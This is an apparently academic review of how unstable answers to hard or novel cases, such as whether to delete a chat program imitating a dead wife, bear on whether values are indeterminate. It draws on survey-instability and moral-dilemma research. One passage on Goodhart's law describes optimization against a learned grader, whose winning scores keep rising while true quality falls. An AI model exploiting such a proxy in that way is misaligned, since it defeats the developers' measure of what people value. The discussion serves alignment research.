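# Measuring value indeterminacy through unstable judgments on novel cases

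## What it means for a value to be indeterminate, and why judgments vary for other reasons

A value is indeterminate on a case when there is no fact about which verdict it gives. Researchers look for indeterminacy mostly by giving people or language models a hard case and checking whether their answers are stable. But answers vary for many reasons, and most of them don't make the value indeterminate.

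In a case that few people have faced, a woman has died, and her husband pays a company for a chat program that imitates her using thirty years of her letters and messages. He talks to it every evening. Their daughter finds this unbearable and asks the company to delete the program. On Monday, a researcher asks Ana, who has never met the family, whether the company should delete it, and she says yes. When the researcher asks her again on Friday, she says no. Suppose she consulted the same value, respect for the dead, both times.

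### Six explanations for one reversal

The most mundane explanation is noise, where a passing cause such as inattention, fatigue or a slip changes the answer but not the value. Ana may have pressed the wrong button on Friday, for example. Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, describe parents who, after a bad day at work or a bad night's sleep, let their children watch television too late, against values the parents cherish. One such evening doesn't show that the parents have no view about bedtime. Asking the same question again soon afterwards helps to isolate noise. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, a study of how people rank their life values, repeated its questions within minutes because such values change over years.

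Ignorance is much harder to tell from indeterminacy. If Ana is ignorant, there is a fact about what respect for the dead requires here, but she does not know it, so her guesses differ from day to day. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The choice stays hard even if the student has a perfect forecast of what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Wang concludes that the difficulty comes from the values. But the forecast removes only ignorance about consequences. The student might still not know how his own values weigh the two options. A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, think that every hard choice is like this, just as some think that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can locate. Wang rejects epistemicism without arguing against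 it.

Ana may also have changed her mind for a reason. On Wednesday she thought about diaries, which families often keep although the writer would have burned them, and she came to think that keeping the program wrongs nobody. On Friday she can explain the change, and she regards Monday's answer as a mistake. Her value, as she held it, determined an answer on both days. Hermerén and colleagues distinguish value uncertainty, when a person cannot at one time rank her values or say how far apart they are, from value instability, when the ranking or the distances change between two times. A person can be certain on both days and have changed her mind in between, so different answers on Monday and Friday are at most evidence of instability and don't show whether Ana was ever uncertain.

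Judgments can also vary because people construct a preference while answering, partly in response to how the question is put. If Monday's form used the phrase "letting her go" and Friday's used "erasing what remains of her", Ana might have based each answer on a consideration that the wording suggested. The research that Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference* supports the view that preferences do not exist until people are asked for them. In one experiment, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a cash value on each. About 41 percent chose the air but priced the computer higher, presumably because people look for reasons when they choose, and the nobler reasons favour air, whereas setting a price makes them think of what computers cost. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports similar reversals when people judge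 how ethical a treatment is, so moral judgments can be affected too.

The two answers may not concern the same case. The story above leaves out whether the dead woman agreed to the program. If Ana assumed on Monday that she had not, and on Friday that she had, her answers are consistent. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick point out in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* that people add details to a sketchy question to make it concrete enough to answer, and may end up evaluating a different offer from the one proposed. Fischhoff gives an example in *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough*, in Scientific American. Strong opponents of nuclear power gave very low estimates of its annual death toll, which looked incoherent until the researchers asked what they meant by "risk" and learned that they had a very bad year in mind rather than an average one.

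The remaining possibility is that Ana's value is indeterminate. Her respect for the dead developed around burials, wills and old letters, and it may not settle what to do with a program that talks the way the dead woman did. If so, neither answer is an error, and learning more about the value would not give her a verdict. She could still decide. Wang holds that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating, forming a preference they did not have before without learning anything new about their situation. Such a person has made a verdict rather than found one, though an observer may not be able to tell the difference.

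Some of these explanations can be true together. If a respondent's value doesn't settle a case but she must answer yes or no, she has to base her answer on something else, and the question's wording is an obvious candidate. So indeterminacy makes construction likely. Construction is weaker evidence of indeterminacy, because a hurried respondent may rely on the wording even when careful thought would have shown that her value settles the case.

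Steady answers also don't prove that there was a verdict to report. In an early experiment that Slovic describes, participants adjusted pairs of options until the two were equally attractive, then chose between them in a later session. They tended to choose whichever option was better on the more important dimension, such as the more accurate typist over the faster one. A tie-breaking habit like this can produce very regular choices between options that the person has judged equally attractive. If Ana habitually sided with the widowed spouse, she might answer no every Friday for a year.

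Judgments from more than one person can also vary because of stable disagreement, in which people give different verdicts and each person repeats their own when asked again. For example, Ana might always say yes and her brother always say no. The pooled answers of many such pairs would split evenly, as would the answers of people who decided by tossing a coin. Only asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases, because the siblings would repeat their answers while about half of the coin-tossers would switch. This kind of disagreement can persist even when people agree on the facts. Fischhoff gives the example of carbon capture in Scientific American. Some people who like it for keeping carbon dioxide out of the air would oppose fitting it to coal plants, because cleaner coal may make mountaintop mining more acceptable.

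### Whose value is at issue

So far the value has been Ana's own, and her answers are about the best evidence of a personal value. If she keeps wavering when she is rested, has read the case carefully and has thought it over, it is hard to say what the hidden verdict would consist in.

A group is different because it can lack a verdict even when every member has one. Suppose the family must choose between keeping the program running, sealing it in an archive and deleting it. The husband ranks them keep, archive, delete. The daughter ranks them delete, keep, archive, because she thinks her father may as well have the program if it must exist. A son ranks them archive, delete, keep. A majority (husband and daughter) prefers keeping to archiving, another (husband and son) prefers archiving to deleting, and a third (daughter and son) prefers deleting to keeping. These majority preferences form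 a cycle, and asking everyone again won't break it, because nobody is unsure. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, call this structural indeterminacy, where standard rules for combining preferences have no solution, and distinguish it from epistemic indeterminacy, where the recorded preferences are incomplete. Whether the family has a verdict depends on the rule it uses, since it would have one if it let the husband decide.

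If the value in question is morality itself, understood as something people can be right or wrong about, the same data are weaker evidence of indeterminacy. Ana's reversal would then mainly be evidence of how well she knows what morality requires. A moral question might have a definite answer even if everyone wavers on it, or lack one even if everyone agrees. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin's thesis that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure is a claim about morality in this sense. *The Specification Trap* (2025) interprets Berlin as saying that no right weighting of these values exists, not just that nobody has discovered it yet. A survey can make that thesis more or less plausible, but inferring it from survey answers requires a further premise about how moral facts depend on what people think.

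### Why novel cases are the place to look

On a familiar case, habit, precedent and other people's reactions have already pushed a person's values one way or the other. A novel case, one unlike those in which the person's values formed, has no such history. In *Knowing What You Want*, a 1980 chapter reprinted in 1988, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people facing complex, unfamiliar issues may have poorly formed or even incoherent values. Small changes in how a researcher poses the issue, phrases the question or records the answer can then change the values people express. The psychologists called such values labile, or easily shifted. Questioning can add random error by confusing people and systematic error by hinting at the correct response. It can also make judgments too extreme by suggesting that people's opinions are clearer than they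 are. This false clarity is the worst of the three problems for anyone looking for indeterminacy, because a firm answer gives no sign that the underlying value is indeterminate.

Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argues that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to build specific preferences from more basic values. How much they have to build varies. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, arrange goods by how much experience people have of buying them, from groceries through cars and houses to endangered species, for which the link between value and money is so weak that it may not exist.

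They illustrate this with an experiment on how serious people think various deaths are for society. One group rated a death from each of 34 causes as a multiple of a standard loss of $1,000,000, and another group did the same with a standard of $10,000. If people had a dollar value in mind for each death, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost the same. A death from alcohol was rated at 0.91 of the standard in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies values of about $910,000 and $8,900. Yet the two groups' average multipliers correlated at 0.94 across causes, so the comparisons among causes were stable even though the implied dollar values were not. Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations, and since each person saw only one standard, the experiment did not show that any individual was inconsistent.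 Still, it is a good reason not to treat indeterminacy as all or nothing, since a value may determine which of two deaths is worse without determining a dollar amount for either.

In the 1980 claim, the phrase "people do not know what they want" covers both ignorance and indeterminacy, and we would expect either to produce labile answers. Unfamiliarity also does not always make answers labile. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of how people value states of health, found little evidence that reflection altered preferences, and suggests that only a minority of people develop their preferences during the questioning. Indeterminacy is most likely in novel cases, but each case still needs to be checked for it.

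### Goodhart's law and the reason for measuring

Goodhart's law is the practical reason to tell these explanations apart. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Strathern later gave the point its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a numerical example. A system produced many candidate answers to a problem, and a learned grader picked the one it scored highest. With more candidates, the winning score kept rising, but the true quality of the winners peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 at 2,048. When the system instead picked winners by executing the candidates, quality rose steadily to 0.83.

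AI developers rely on measures of this kind because they cannot directly observe what people value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that even a small error in such a measure can lead to the worst outcome. In their simplest model, human values give every state of a finite world a number from 0 to 1. If the numbers are not all equal and none is 1, unlimited optimization of a proxy that is wrong about a single state can drive human value to its minimum. Their example is a railway junction with four switch settings, where the AI system agrees with the humans about three and gives the top score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. More feedback would fix that error, because people have a verdict on collisions. But strong optimization also reaches cases unlike any that annotators (the people who label training examples) have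 judged, and human values may not supply a number for these cases. The data alone will not reveal this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the usual procedure makes people state a preference and does not let them call two options incomparable. If Ana had been an annotator, the developer would have received a yes or a no that looked as good as any label about trains. If she was ignorant or tired, asking more would improve the measure. If her value gives no verdict, the measure has no correct answer to match, and the developer has to leave the case open or get someone with the standing to decide it.

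## What repeated answers can reveal about the person answering

The simplest way to check whether an answer is stable is to ask the question again. Survey researchers have done this since the 1940s, mostly with political questions, and for sixty years they have argued about what it means when people change their answers. A small model helps clarify what they disagree about.

### A lean and a disturbance

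Suppose Ana leans towards deleting the chat program, and let d be the strength of her lean. Each time she answers, something passing, such as her mood or a phrase that catches her eye, pushes her one way or the other. These pushes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s. Ana gives her favoured answer unless a push against it is larger than d, so the chance that she gives it is

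p = Φ(d/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If she has no lean, p is 0.5 and she might as well toss a coin. If d equals s, p is 0.84, and if d is twice s, p is 0.98.

Ana flips if she gives her favoured answer on Monday and the other one on Friday, or the reverse. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so her chance of flipping is 2p(1 − p). That comes to 50 percent if she answers by tossing a coin, 27 percent when d equals s, and 4 percent when d is twice s. A flip rate of 25 percent is therefore half the rate that pure chance would produce.

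The value of p depends only on the ratio of d to s. A person with a firm view (large d) who answers carelessly (large s) can therefore have the same p as a person with a weak view who answers very carefully, and no number of repetitions will distinguish them. Much of the dispute among survey researchers is about whether people change their answers because d is small or because s is large, and if s is large, whether the question or the person is responsible.

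### Two populations with the same flip rate

Very different groups can have the same flip rate. In population A, everyone leans toward one answer and gives it with probability p = 0.92. In population B, about 29.4 percent of people answer as if tossing a fair coin each time, and the rest never change their answer. The yes and no sides are equally large in both populations. The flip rate in A is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 14.7 percent. In B, only the coin-tossers flip, and they do so half the time, which also gives 14.7 percent. A researcher who took coin-tossing as a sign of indeterminacy would want to tell these populations apart, because only B contains coin-tossers.

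A third session adds no information beyond the flip rate, so it doesn't help to distinguish A from B. In both populations, exactly half of those who flipped between the first two sessions flip again in the third. Those who flipped in B are all coin-tossers, so they are likely to flip again. In A a flip was only a slip, but people who slipped in the second session usually return to their favoured answer in the third, and that return counts as another flip. Among those who didn't flip the first time, 8.6 percent flip the next time in both populations. The match doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Three yes-or-no answers either all agree or leave one odd one out, and a person's chance of producing an odd one out is 3p(1 − p), which is always one and a half times her chance of flipping between two sessions.

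Four sessions do separate the populations:

| One person's four answers | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Three against one | 25.1% | 14.7% |
| Two against two | 3.3% | 11.0% |

Isolated slips are common in A, but two slips by the same person are rare. In a sample of 200 people, about 7 would split two against two in A and about 22 in B, so a survey of this size could tell them apart. Real populations are probably more varied than either, with values of p spread between 0.5 and 1. Four sessions are enough to estimate the average of p(1 − p) across people and how much it varies, much as variance models for annotators' labels do, but not to count the coin-tossers exactly.

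These calculations assume that a person's answers are independent of each other once p is fixed, that she doesn't remember her earlier answers, and that her view hasn't changed in between. If Ana remembers saying yes and wants to look consistent, she will flip less often than the formula predicts, and a researcher will overestimate her lean. The same happens if she is in the same bad mood at both sessions. Someone who answers yes, yes, no, no may have changed her mind once, for a good reason, yet she would still be in the bottom row of the table with the coin-tossers. The order of the answers can help distinguish these cases. Coin-tossers whose answers split two against two produce the six possible orders equally often, so only a third of them should switch just once. A larger share would suggest that some people had changed their minds.

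A person can answer at random without having an indeterminate value. Ana may guess each time because she doesn't know what respect for the dead requires, just as most people would guess if asked whether the thousandth digit of pi is odd. Or the considerations on each side may balance exactly, in which case her value does determine an answer, which is that the options tie. Or she may not be reading the question. A p of 0.5 fits each of these explanations as well as it fits indeterminacy.

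### The dispute over non-attitudes

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that many answers to political surveys are non-attitudes, given by people who have no view on the question. The evidence, reviewed at length in *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), came from a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5. Converse doubted that so many people were changing their minds, because the overall split of opinion barely moved, and changes in opposite directions would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes should accumulate and make the match worse over time.

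Converse's explanation, the "black-and-white" model, is essentially population B. In this model, some people hold a fixed view, everyone else answers at random, and nobody changes their mind. If so, the people who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 were all guessing, and their 1958 answers should be unrelated to their 1960 answers. The model predicted the observed correlations almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. It came close on the other questions, and Converse attributed the remaining gap to a small amount of real opinion change.

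This good fit is evidence against real changes of opinion, but it doesn't favour coin-tossers over people who have a view and waver. When answers fall on two sides, people in population A who flip between the first two sessions also give third answers that are unrelated to their second. Any mixture of leans produces this result, as long as the leans stay fixed and the disturbances are independent.

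Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. In the model, this means that d is fairly large for most people, and s is large because the wording is vague. For example, a person who wants private housing and public electricity could truthfully answer the power-and-housing question either way. Achen estimated the size of the error from the same panel and concluded that it accounts for nearly all the inconsistency. If uninformed respondents were the cause, the errors should also have been much larger for some kinds of people than for others, but Achen found only slight differences. Converse's own practice gives this view some support, because he had to revise the questions for members of Congress, who found the simplistic wording hard to answer. But Smith reports Converse's reply that the same team had written questions on other subjects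 that people answered consistently.

Achen's statistics estimate the amount of error but not its source. Attributing that error to vagueness is therefore an interpretation, as is attributing changes in people's answers to non-attitudes.

Separate evidence supports Converse's claim that some people answer questions on which they have no view. Smith describes a survey in the Cincinnati area in which 33 percent of respondents took sides on a law that did not exist. In a national survey, between 26 and 31 percent offered opinions on two real but extremely obscure bills. Many respondents seem to have guessed from the name of one, the Monetary Control Act, that it would curb inflation, and supported it for that reason, though it actually deals with bank regulation. These people would probably give the same answer next month, since their dislike of inflation is stable. So Converse was wrong to assume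 that answers given without a view must be random.

Smith also shows why it matters whether a person has no view or is torn. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers noted what respondents seemed to mean by "don't know" and coded 45 percent of these replies as ambivalence. In the 1956 election study, about 61 percent of the people who didn't take a side had no opinion, while about 34 percent chose "not sure, it depends". If people who decline to answer include both kinds, people who hide their doubts and pick an answer probably do too.

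In *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1990), Feldman tried to settle the dispute with panels that had answered five times, because three waves contain too little information to check how well either model fits and give unreliable estimates of the error. Feldman found evidence for both models and concluded that neither was adequate. In *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (2001), Hill kept Converse's two groups and added a third for people who change their opinions for reasons. Hill applied this model to four waves of answers from Swiss citizens about reducing pollution, collected over nearly two years. The unstable group's answers seemed to reflect ambivalence rather than random answering, and Hill found that poor questions could not explain most of the instability.

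The idea of ambivalence Hill had in mind comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who developed it with Feldman. They argue that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue, and that a survey answer depends on which ones come to mind at that moment. Ana might think of the daughter's distress on Monday and the widower's evenings on Friday. On this account, the variation comes from within Ana, so clearer wording would not remove it, but her answers are more than noise because each reflects something she cares about. Her value could still be determinate. If four fifths of the considerations she might think of favour deletion, she clearly leans towards it, even if she happens to think of the others one day. The case for indeterminacy would be stronger if the considerations had no definite weights relative to each other, but repeated answers do not show whether they do.

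Freeder, Lenz and Turney found in 2019 that voters who understand issues in the way their party does give steadier answers. This may be because political knowledge produces real opinions. But a voter who knows her party's position could also recall it each time, which would steady her answers whether or not her own values settle the issue. A person can also have a genuine lean without knowing many facts. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage on principle without knowing what it is.

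### The Harvard study

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), the political scientists Libby Jenke of the University of Houston and Gary King of Harvard revisited the problem using 59 surveys. They conclude that much of the instability comes from randomness in people themselves, and that neither missing preferences nor bad questions can explain most of it.

Earlier studies usually repeated their questions after weeks, months or years. After a short gap, people may remember their answers, and after a long one, they may have changed their minds. Some people also drop out in between, and their answers may be less stable than those of the people who stay. Jenke and King avoided the long gap by asking the question twice in one survey, with several similar questions in between. Their standard question describes two fictional candidates and asks which one the respondent would vote for.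 The conference slides *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (King and Jenke, 2026) give an example with 13 attributes. One candidate is a Republican who opposes abortion, has a favourability rating of 70 percent and wants to give undocumented immigrants citizenship or guest-worker status. The other is a Democrat who supports abortion rights, has a rating of 34 percent and opposes either status for these immigrants.

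This much detail is meant to be hard to remember. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned having seen a question twice. That is weak evidence on its own, since few people volunteer such remarks, but Jenke and King also asked 106 people directly. Those who said they remembered the candidates were no better at recalling their earlier choice than those who said they didn't.

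Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23.0 percent of respondents flipped. Jenke and King compare this with a 1948 study in Elmira that asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. Because some people dropped out, the flip rate there could have been anywhere between 11 and 33 percent, with a midpoint of 22 percent. Jenke and King treat the two rates as indistinguishable, which is true mostly because the range is so wide. The rate could have doubled since 1948, or fallen by a quarter, and still fit the data. The questions also differ, since voters in 1948 were choosing between real candidates in the middle of a campaign. The comparison shows no sign of change, but the slides' phrase "unchanged for 75 years" is too strong.

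Jenke and King use the same formula, 2p(1 − p), for one person's chance of flipping. If all their respondents were alike, a flip rate of 23 percent would mean that each gave the favoured answer about 87 percent of the time. But the rate would be the same if 46 percent of them tossed coins and the rest never changed their answers. The flip rate from two answers per person can't distinguish these possibilities, so the case against coin-tossing needs other evidence.

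According to Jenke and King's *Supplementary Appendix* (2026), the two candidates usually swapped places when the question was repeated. A respondent who always clicked on the left-hand candidate would therefore count as flipping whenever the candidates swapped. This is a good way to catch people who choose by position, but it means that the 23 percent mixes random wavering with an effect of presentation.

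### How well the older explanations survive

Jenke and King mostly cite other people's work to argue against non-attitudes. Decades of surveys have found systematic, repeatable patterns in public opinion, and attempts to change people's minds usually fail, which would be odd if people had no views to change. So people do have preferences on major issues. But these patterns could still appear if a large minority answered at random, because random answers for and against mostly cancel out and the steady majority would still produce the patterns. A person can also have firm views on abortion and on immigration without having any view about how to trade one off against the other, which choosing between the two fictional candidates requires. This choice is fairly novel for most voters, and their preferences on major issues may not settle it.

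They ran nine comparisons to test whether bad questions explain the flips. Four compared an older question from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, with a version that researchers had improved. The flip rate rose slightly in two comparisons and fell by slightly more in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But these surveys had only 106 to 120 respondents each, or about 55 per version. With a flip rate near 25 percent, that gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so better wording could have halved the flip rate without producing a statistically significant difference. The comparisons therefore do little to refute Achen. A better argument against him is that researchers have spent decades improving their questions, with no sign that people's answers have become steadier.

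The other five comparisons tested Zaller and Feldman's idea. If people flip because different considerations come to mind, then reminding them of the same consideration before both questions should make them flip less. Jenke and King used reminders about candidates' age, personal qualities, race and gender, as well as an extra question about candidates, and found almost no effect on flipping. But people don't seem to have had the same consideration in mind both times. In the appendix, the reminder about age shifted the first choice by about 11 percentage points and the repeated choice hardly at all. If people had age in mind only the first time, the experiment didn't create the conditions needed to test the idea.

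Another experiment tested whether people flip because they like the candidates equally. The more attributes the candidates shared, the more people flipped, as the lean-and-disturbance model predicts. Yet about 20 percent flipped even when the candidates differed on every attribute. Jenke and King infer that these flips must have a cause other than indifference. But candidates can differ on every attribute and still be similarly appealing overall. One may be better on party and worse on character, which makes the choice hard. For these respondents, d could be close to zero, or their values might not determine a d at all.

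### Randomness as part of the person

Jenke and King call their own explanation "intrinsic human stochasticity". They argue that a person's answers would vary even if the question were perfect, just as two medical scans of the same patient would differ even with a perfect scanner, because the heart pumps and the lungs move. In the model, this means that s has a minimum above zero, however much the questionnaire improves.

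Jenke and King's most direct evidence comes from eight surveys that tried to control what respondents knew about their own interests. In a typical survey, respondents were told only that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and candidate B a one in four chance. They then voted in races for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but between 45 and 66 percent of respondents, depending on the survey, did not choose consistently, with an average of 50.5 percent. Jenke and King think that many of them were probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is likely to be the better one. With odds of 70 to 30, matching is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always choosing the likelier option is right 70 percent of the time.

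These results show that many people don't do what expected-utility theory recommends, but they are weaker evidence that people answer randomly. In five of the eight surveys, the votes were for four separate offices, so a respondent who chose A three times and B once may have been spreading her bets on purpose. In another survey, respondents divided ten votes between two candidates, and someone who gave seven to one and three to the other didn't contradict herself. The remaining two surveys repeated a single choice, with the odds for A and B swapped the second time. In one of these the odds were nine to one. Matching would make only 18 percent of people answer inconsistently there, but the figure was at least 45 percent in all eight surveys, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps some respondents didn't notice the swap, since anyone who then chose A twice would count as inconsistent.

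The evidence on attention is stronger. When Jenke and King allowed people only two seconds for each question, about half flipped, as would be expected from random answers. With six seconds, 26 percent did. Among people with no time limit, the flip rate fell as they spent more time, up to about ten seconds, and then levelled off at about 22 percent. So haste explains why some people flip more than others, but most of the average flip rate remains without it. Worry has a similar effect. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey flipped 13 percentage points more often than the 21 percent rate among those who had not been preoccupied at all. The oldest respondents, who took longer and reported less preoccupation, flipped about 11 points less often than the youngest.

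How often people change their answers also depends heavily on the type of question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53 percent changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation. The 53 percent isn't comparable with the 23 percent, because the question used a seven-point scale and a move from 4 to 5 counted as a change. Random choice among seven points would produce changes 86 percent of the time. Still, the baseline rate of change is close to zero for an easy question, so it can't come from a fixed amount of randomness that people bring to every answer. It depends more on what they must work out to answer.

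An eye-tracking experiment supports the same conclusion. Jenke and King showed people a question twice, recorded where they looked on the screen each time, and measured how far apart the two gaze paths were. To find out how much of the difference came from the equipment, they played a video of one respondent to the tracker twice. The two recordings differed by 258 pixels, against an average of 653 for real people, so at least 60 percent of the difference came from the people. People whose two paths differed more were also more likely to change their answer. This is evidence of intrinsic randomness, as Jenke and King say, but it also fits Zaller and Feldman's account, because a person who looks mainly at the party the first time and at the immigration policy the second is sampling different considerations. Jenke and King accept that such sampling may be one source of the randomness, so the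 two accounts are closer than the reminder experiments suggest.

I think the study makes a good case that careful people answering clear questions still change their answers quite often, but a much weaker case for why they do. Zaller and Feldman complained that measurement error was "essentially an alternative name for 'unexplained variance'". Intrinsic stochasticity is open to the same complaint until someone identifies the processes that produce it.

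Jenke and King define a respondent's preference as a fixed but hidden fact about which option is better for her, and treat her as uncertain about that fact. This definition assumes that every respondent has a verdict, so flipping can only come from ignorance, chance or both. That is reasonable for predicting votes, but it rules out indeterminacy before anyone has answered a question, so the study can't count as evidence against it.

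The results are still useful to anyone who looks for indeterminacy by repeating moral dilemmas, because they show that zero is the wrong baseline for the flip rate. 23 percent is also wrong, because the rate depends so much on the question. A better baseline would be the flip rate on a case of the same length and difficulty that the value clearly settles. For Ana, that might be a case in which the dead woman had forbidden the program in writing and nobody in the family wanted to keep it. If 15 percent of people flipped on that case and 35 percent on the original, the difficulty of reading a long story could not explain the difference. The extra flips would show that people lean less strongly toward one answer, or waver more, on the original case, but they would not show why.

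## Asking the same moral question twice

People expect more consistency from moral judgments than from tastes. Nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday is expected to explain the change. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) examined whether people meet this standard, and they could find only one earlier team that had tested it directly.

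### Six dilemmas, a week apart

The 288 participants, nearly all of them British, read six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people but one other person will die as a result. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can press a switch that sends poisonous gas away from five workers and towards one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient during a routine operation and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, after the researchers had changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise.

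On average, 49 percent of the ratings changed between the two sessions, typically by about two points. Fourteen percent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were not small shifts around the midpoint. Another 11 percent of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. The correlation between sessions, averaged over the dilemmas, was 0.66.

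The rate of reversal was 20 percent for the gas dilemma and 8 percent for the surgeon dilemma, which presumably strikes more people as clear. If even a clear case produces 8 percent, then 8 percentage points of the gas figure may have nothing to do with how hard the moral question is.

Helzer and colleagues (2017) had also reported a correlation of 0.66, in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*. They gave 122 adults the same five yes-or-no dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. But they correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately. Temporary influences partly cancel out in an average, so Helzer's participants were probably less stable on any single dilemma than the matching correlations suggest.

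Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas deliberately set moral concerns against each other. When other researchers repeated questionnaires about general moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, they found correlations between sessions of 0.46 to 0.82. The comparison is rough, because those studies used different rating scales and left longer gaps between sessions.

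### Did people change their minds for reasons?

A person who revises her judgment after thinking a dilemma over isn't wavering. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for such revisions in three ways, using a third session a week later. They analysed the responses of the 241 people who came back for that session and passed an attention check.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong first tested whether the changes persisted, since a change made for a reason should usually last. People who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing on it again, compared with people who had not. They conclude that the changes generally did not persist. The ratio alone doesn't establish this, because it compares two groups and could be large even if most reversals lasted. Given that 14 percent of ratings reversed the first time and 12 percent the second, a ratio of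 five means that roughly a third of those who reversed once did so again. The lean-and-disturbance model, in which nobody's view ever changes, predicts that half would. Some lasting changes of mind could explain the shortfall, but so could people moving back only as far as the midpoint.

If reasons drive the changes, people who are open to revising their beliefs, who enjoy thinking or who do well on trick questions that reward reflection should change their ratings more often. None of these traits predicted whether ratings changed. People who enjoy thinking were very slightly more likely to make reversals, and people who did well on the trick questions were very slightly less likely to. The short questionnaire about enjoying thinking was also unreliable, so its result means little.

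Finally, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants whether they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking about it or discussing it. About 16 percent said they had. These people accounted for about 19 percent of the reversals between the first two sessions, hardly more than their share of the sample. Either reasons cause few reversals or people are bad at noticing and remembering their own changes of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that introspection is often inaccurate, so this test would be weak whatever the result.

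The three tests make it unlikely that most reversals were lasting changes made for reasons, but they don't show what the reversals were instead. Someone who answers "should", "should not" and then "should" has not made one lasting change. She may have a firm view and have slipped in the second session, or she may have no view at all. She may also have been tired, drunk or sitting next to a smelly bin, which are among the influences Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider.

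The reversals were spread thinly over many people, so a small group of careless participants doesn't explain the results either. Of the participants, 46 percent never reversed, 33 percent reversed on one dilemma, 16 percent on two and about 5 percent on more. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on a given dilemma, the figures would have been quite close to these, at 41, 40, 16 and 4 percent. This pattern is compatible both with a little random error in everyone's answers and with most people lacking a view on one or two of the six cases.

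### Who should get the kidney

Repeating the question more often can help, because it takes at least four answers per person to tell occasional slips from choosing at random. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected up to twenty in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They showed people pairs of fictional patients who both needed a kidney and asked which should receive the only one available. Developers of AI tools for hospitals use choices like these to learn people's moral preferences, and they almost always ask each person only once.

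In the larger of two experiments, Study Two, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, the number of elderly relatives who depended on them, their years on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, the second time with the patients on opposite sides and the features in a new order. Boerstler and colleagues analysed the answers of the 52 people who had responded to at least half of the questions.

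Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair of patients that match their most frequent answer. Three of the repeated pairs were uncontroversial. In one, patient A would gain four times as many years of life as patient B, had two dependents while B had none, and had waited longer; 99 percent of choices favoured A. Average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on these pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent on the three controversial pairs.

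The uncontroversial pairs provide the baseline that the dilemma studies lacked. People read the same kind of table and clicked the same buttons, but they almost never changed their answer. The amount of information can't explain the contrast with the controversial pairs, because the uncontroversial example above also differed on all five features. Misclicks are an unlikely cause too, since a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. Haste doesn't fit well either, because on all three controversial pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. On one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average and the usual ones took 9.1.

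There are enough answers to look at individuals. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people always chose the same patient. About one in six gave their most frequent answer less than 70 percent of the time, as most people would if they tossed a coin twenty times. Many others gave theirs between 80 and 99 percent of the time, which would almost never happen with coin tosses. So a minority may have had no preference on a given pair, but roughly a third of the answers that differed from a person's usual choice came from people who clearly had a preference.

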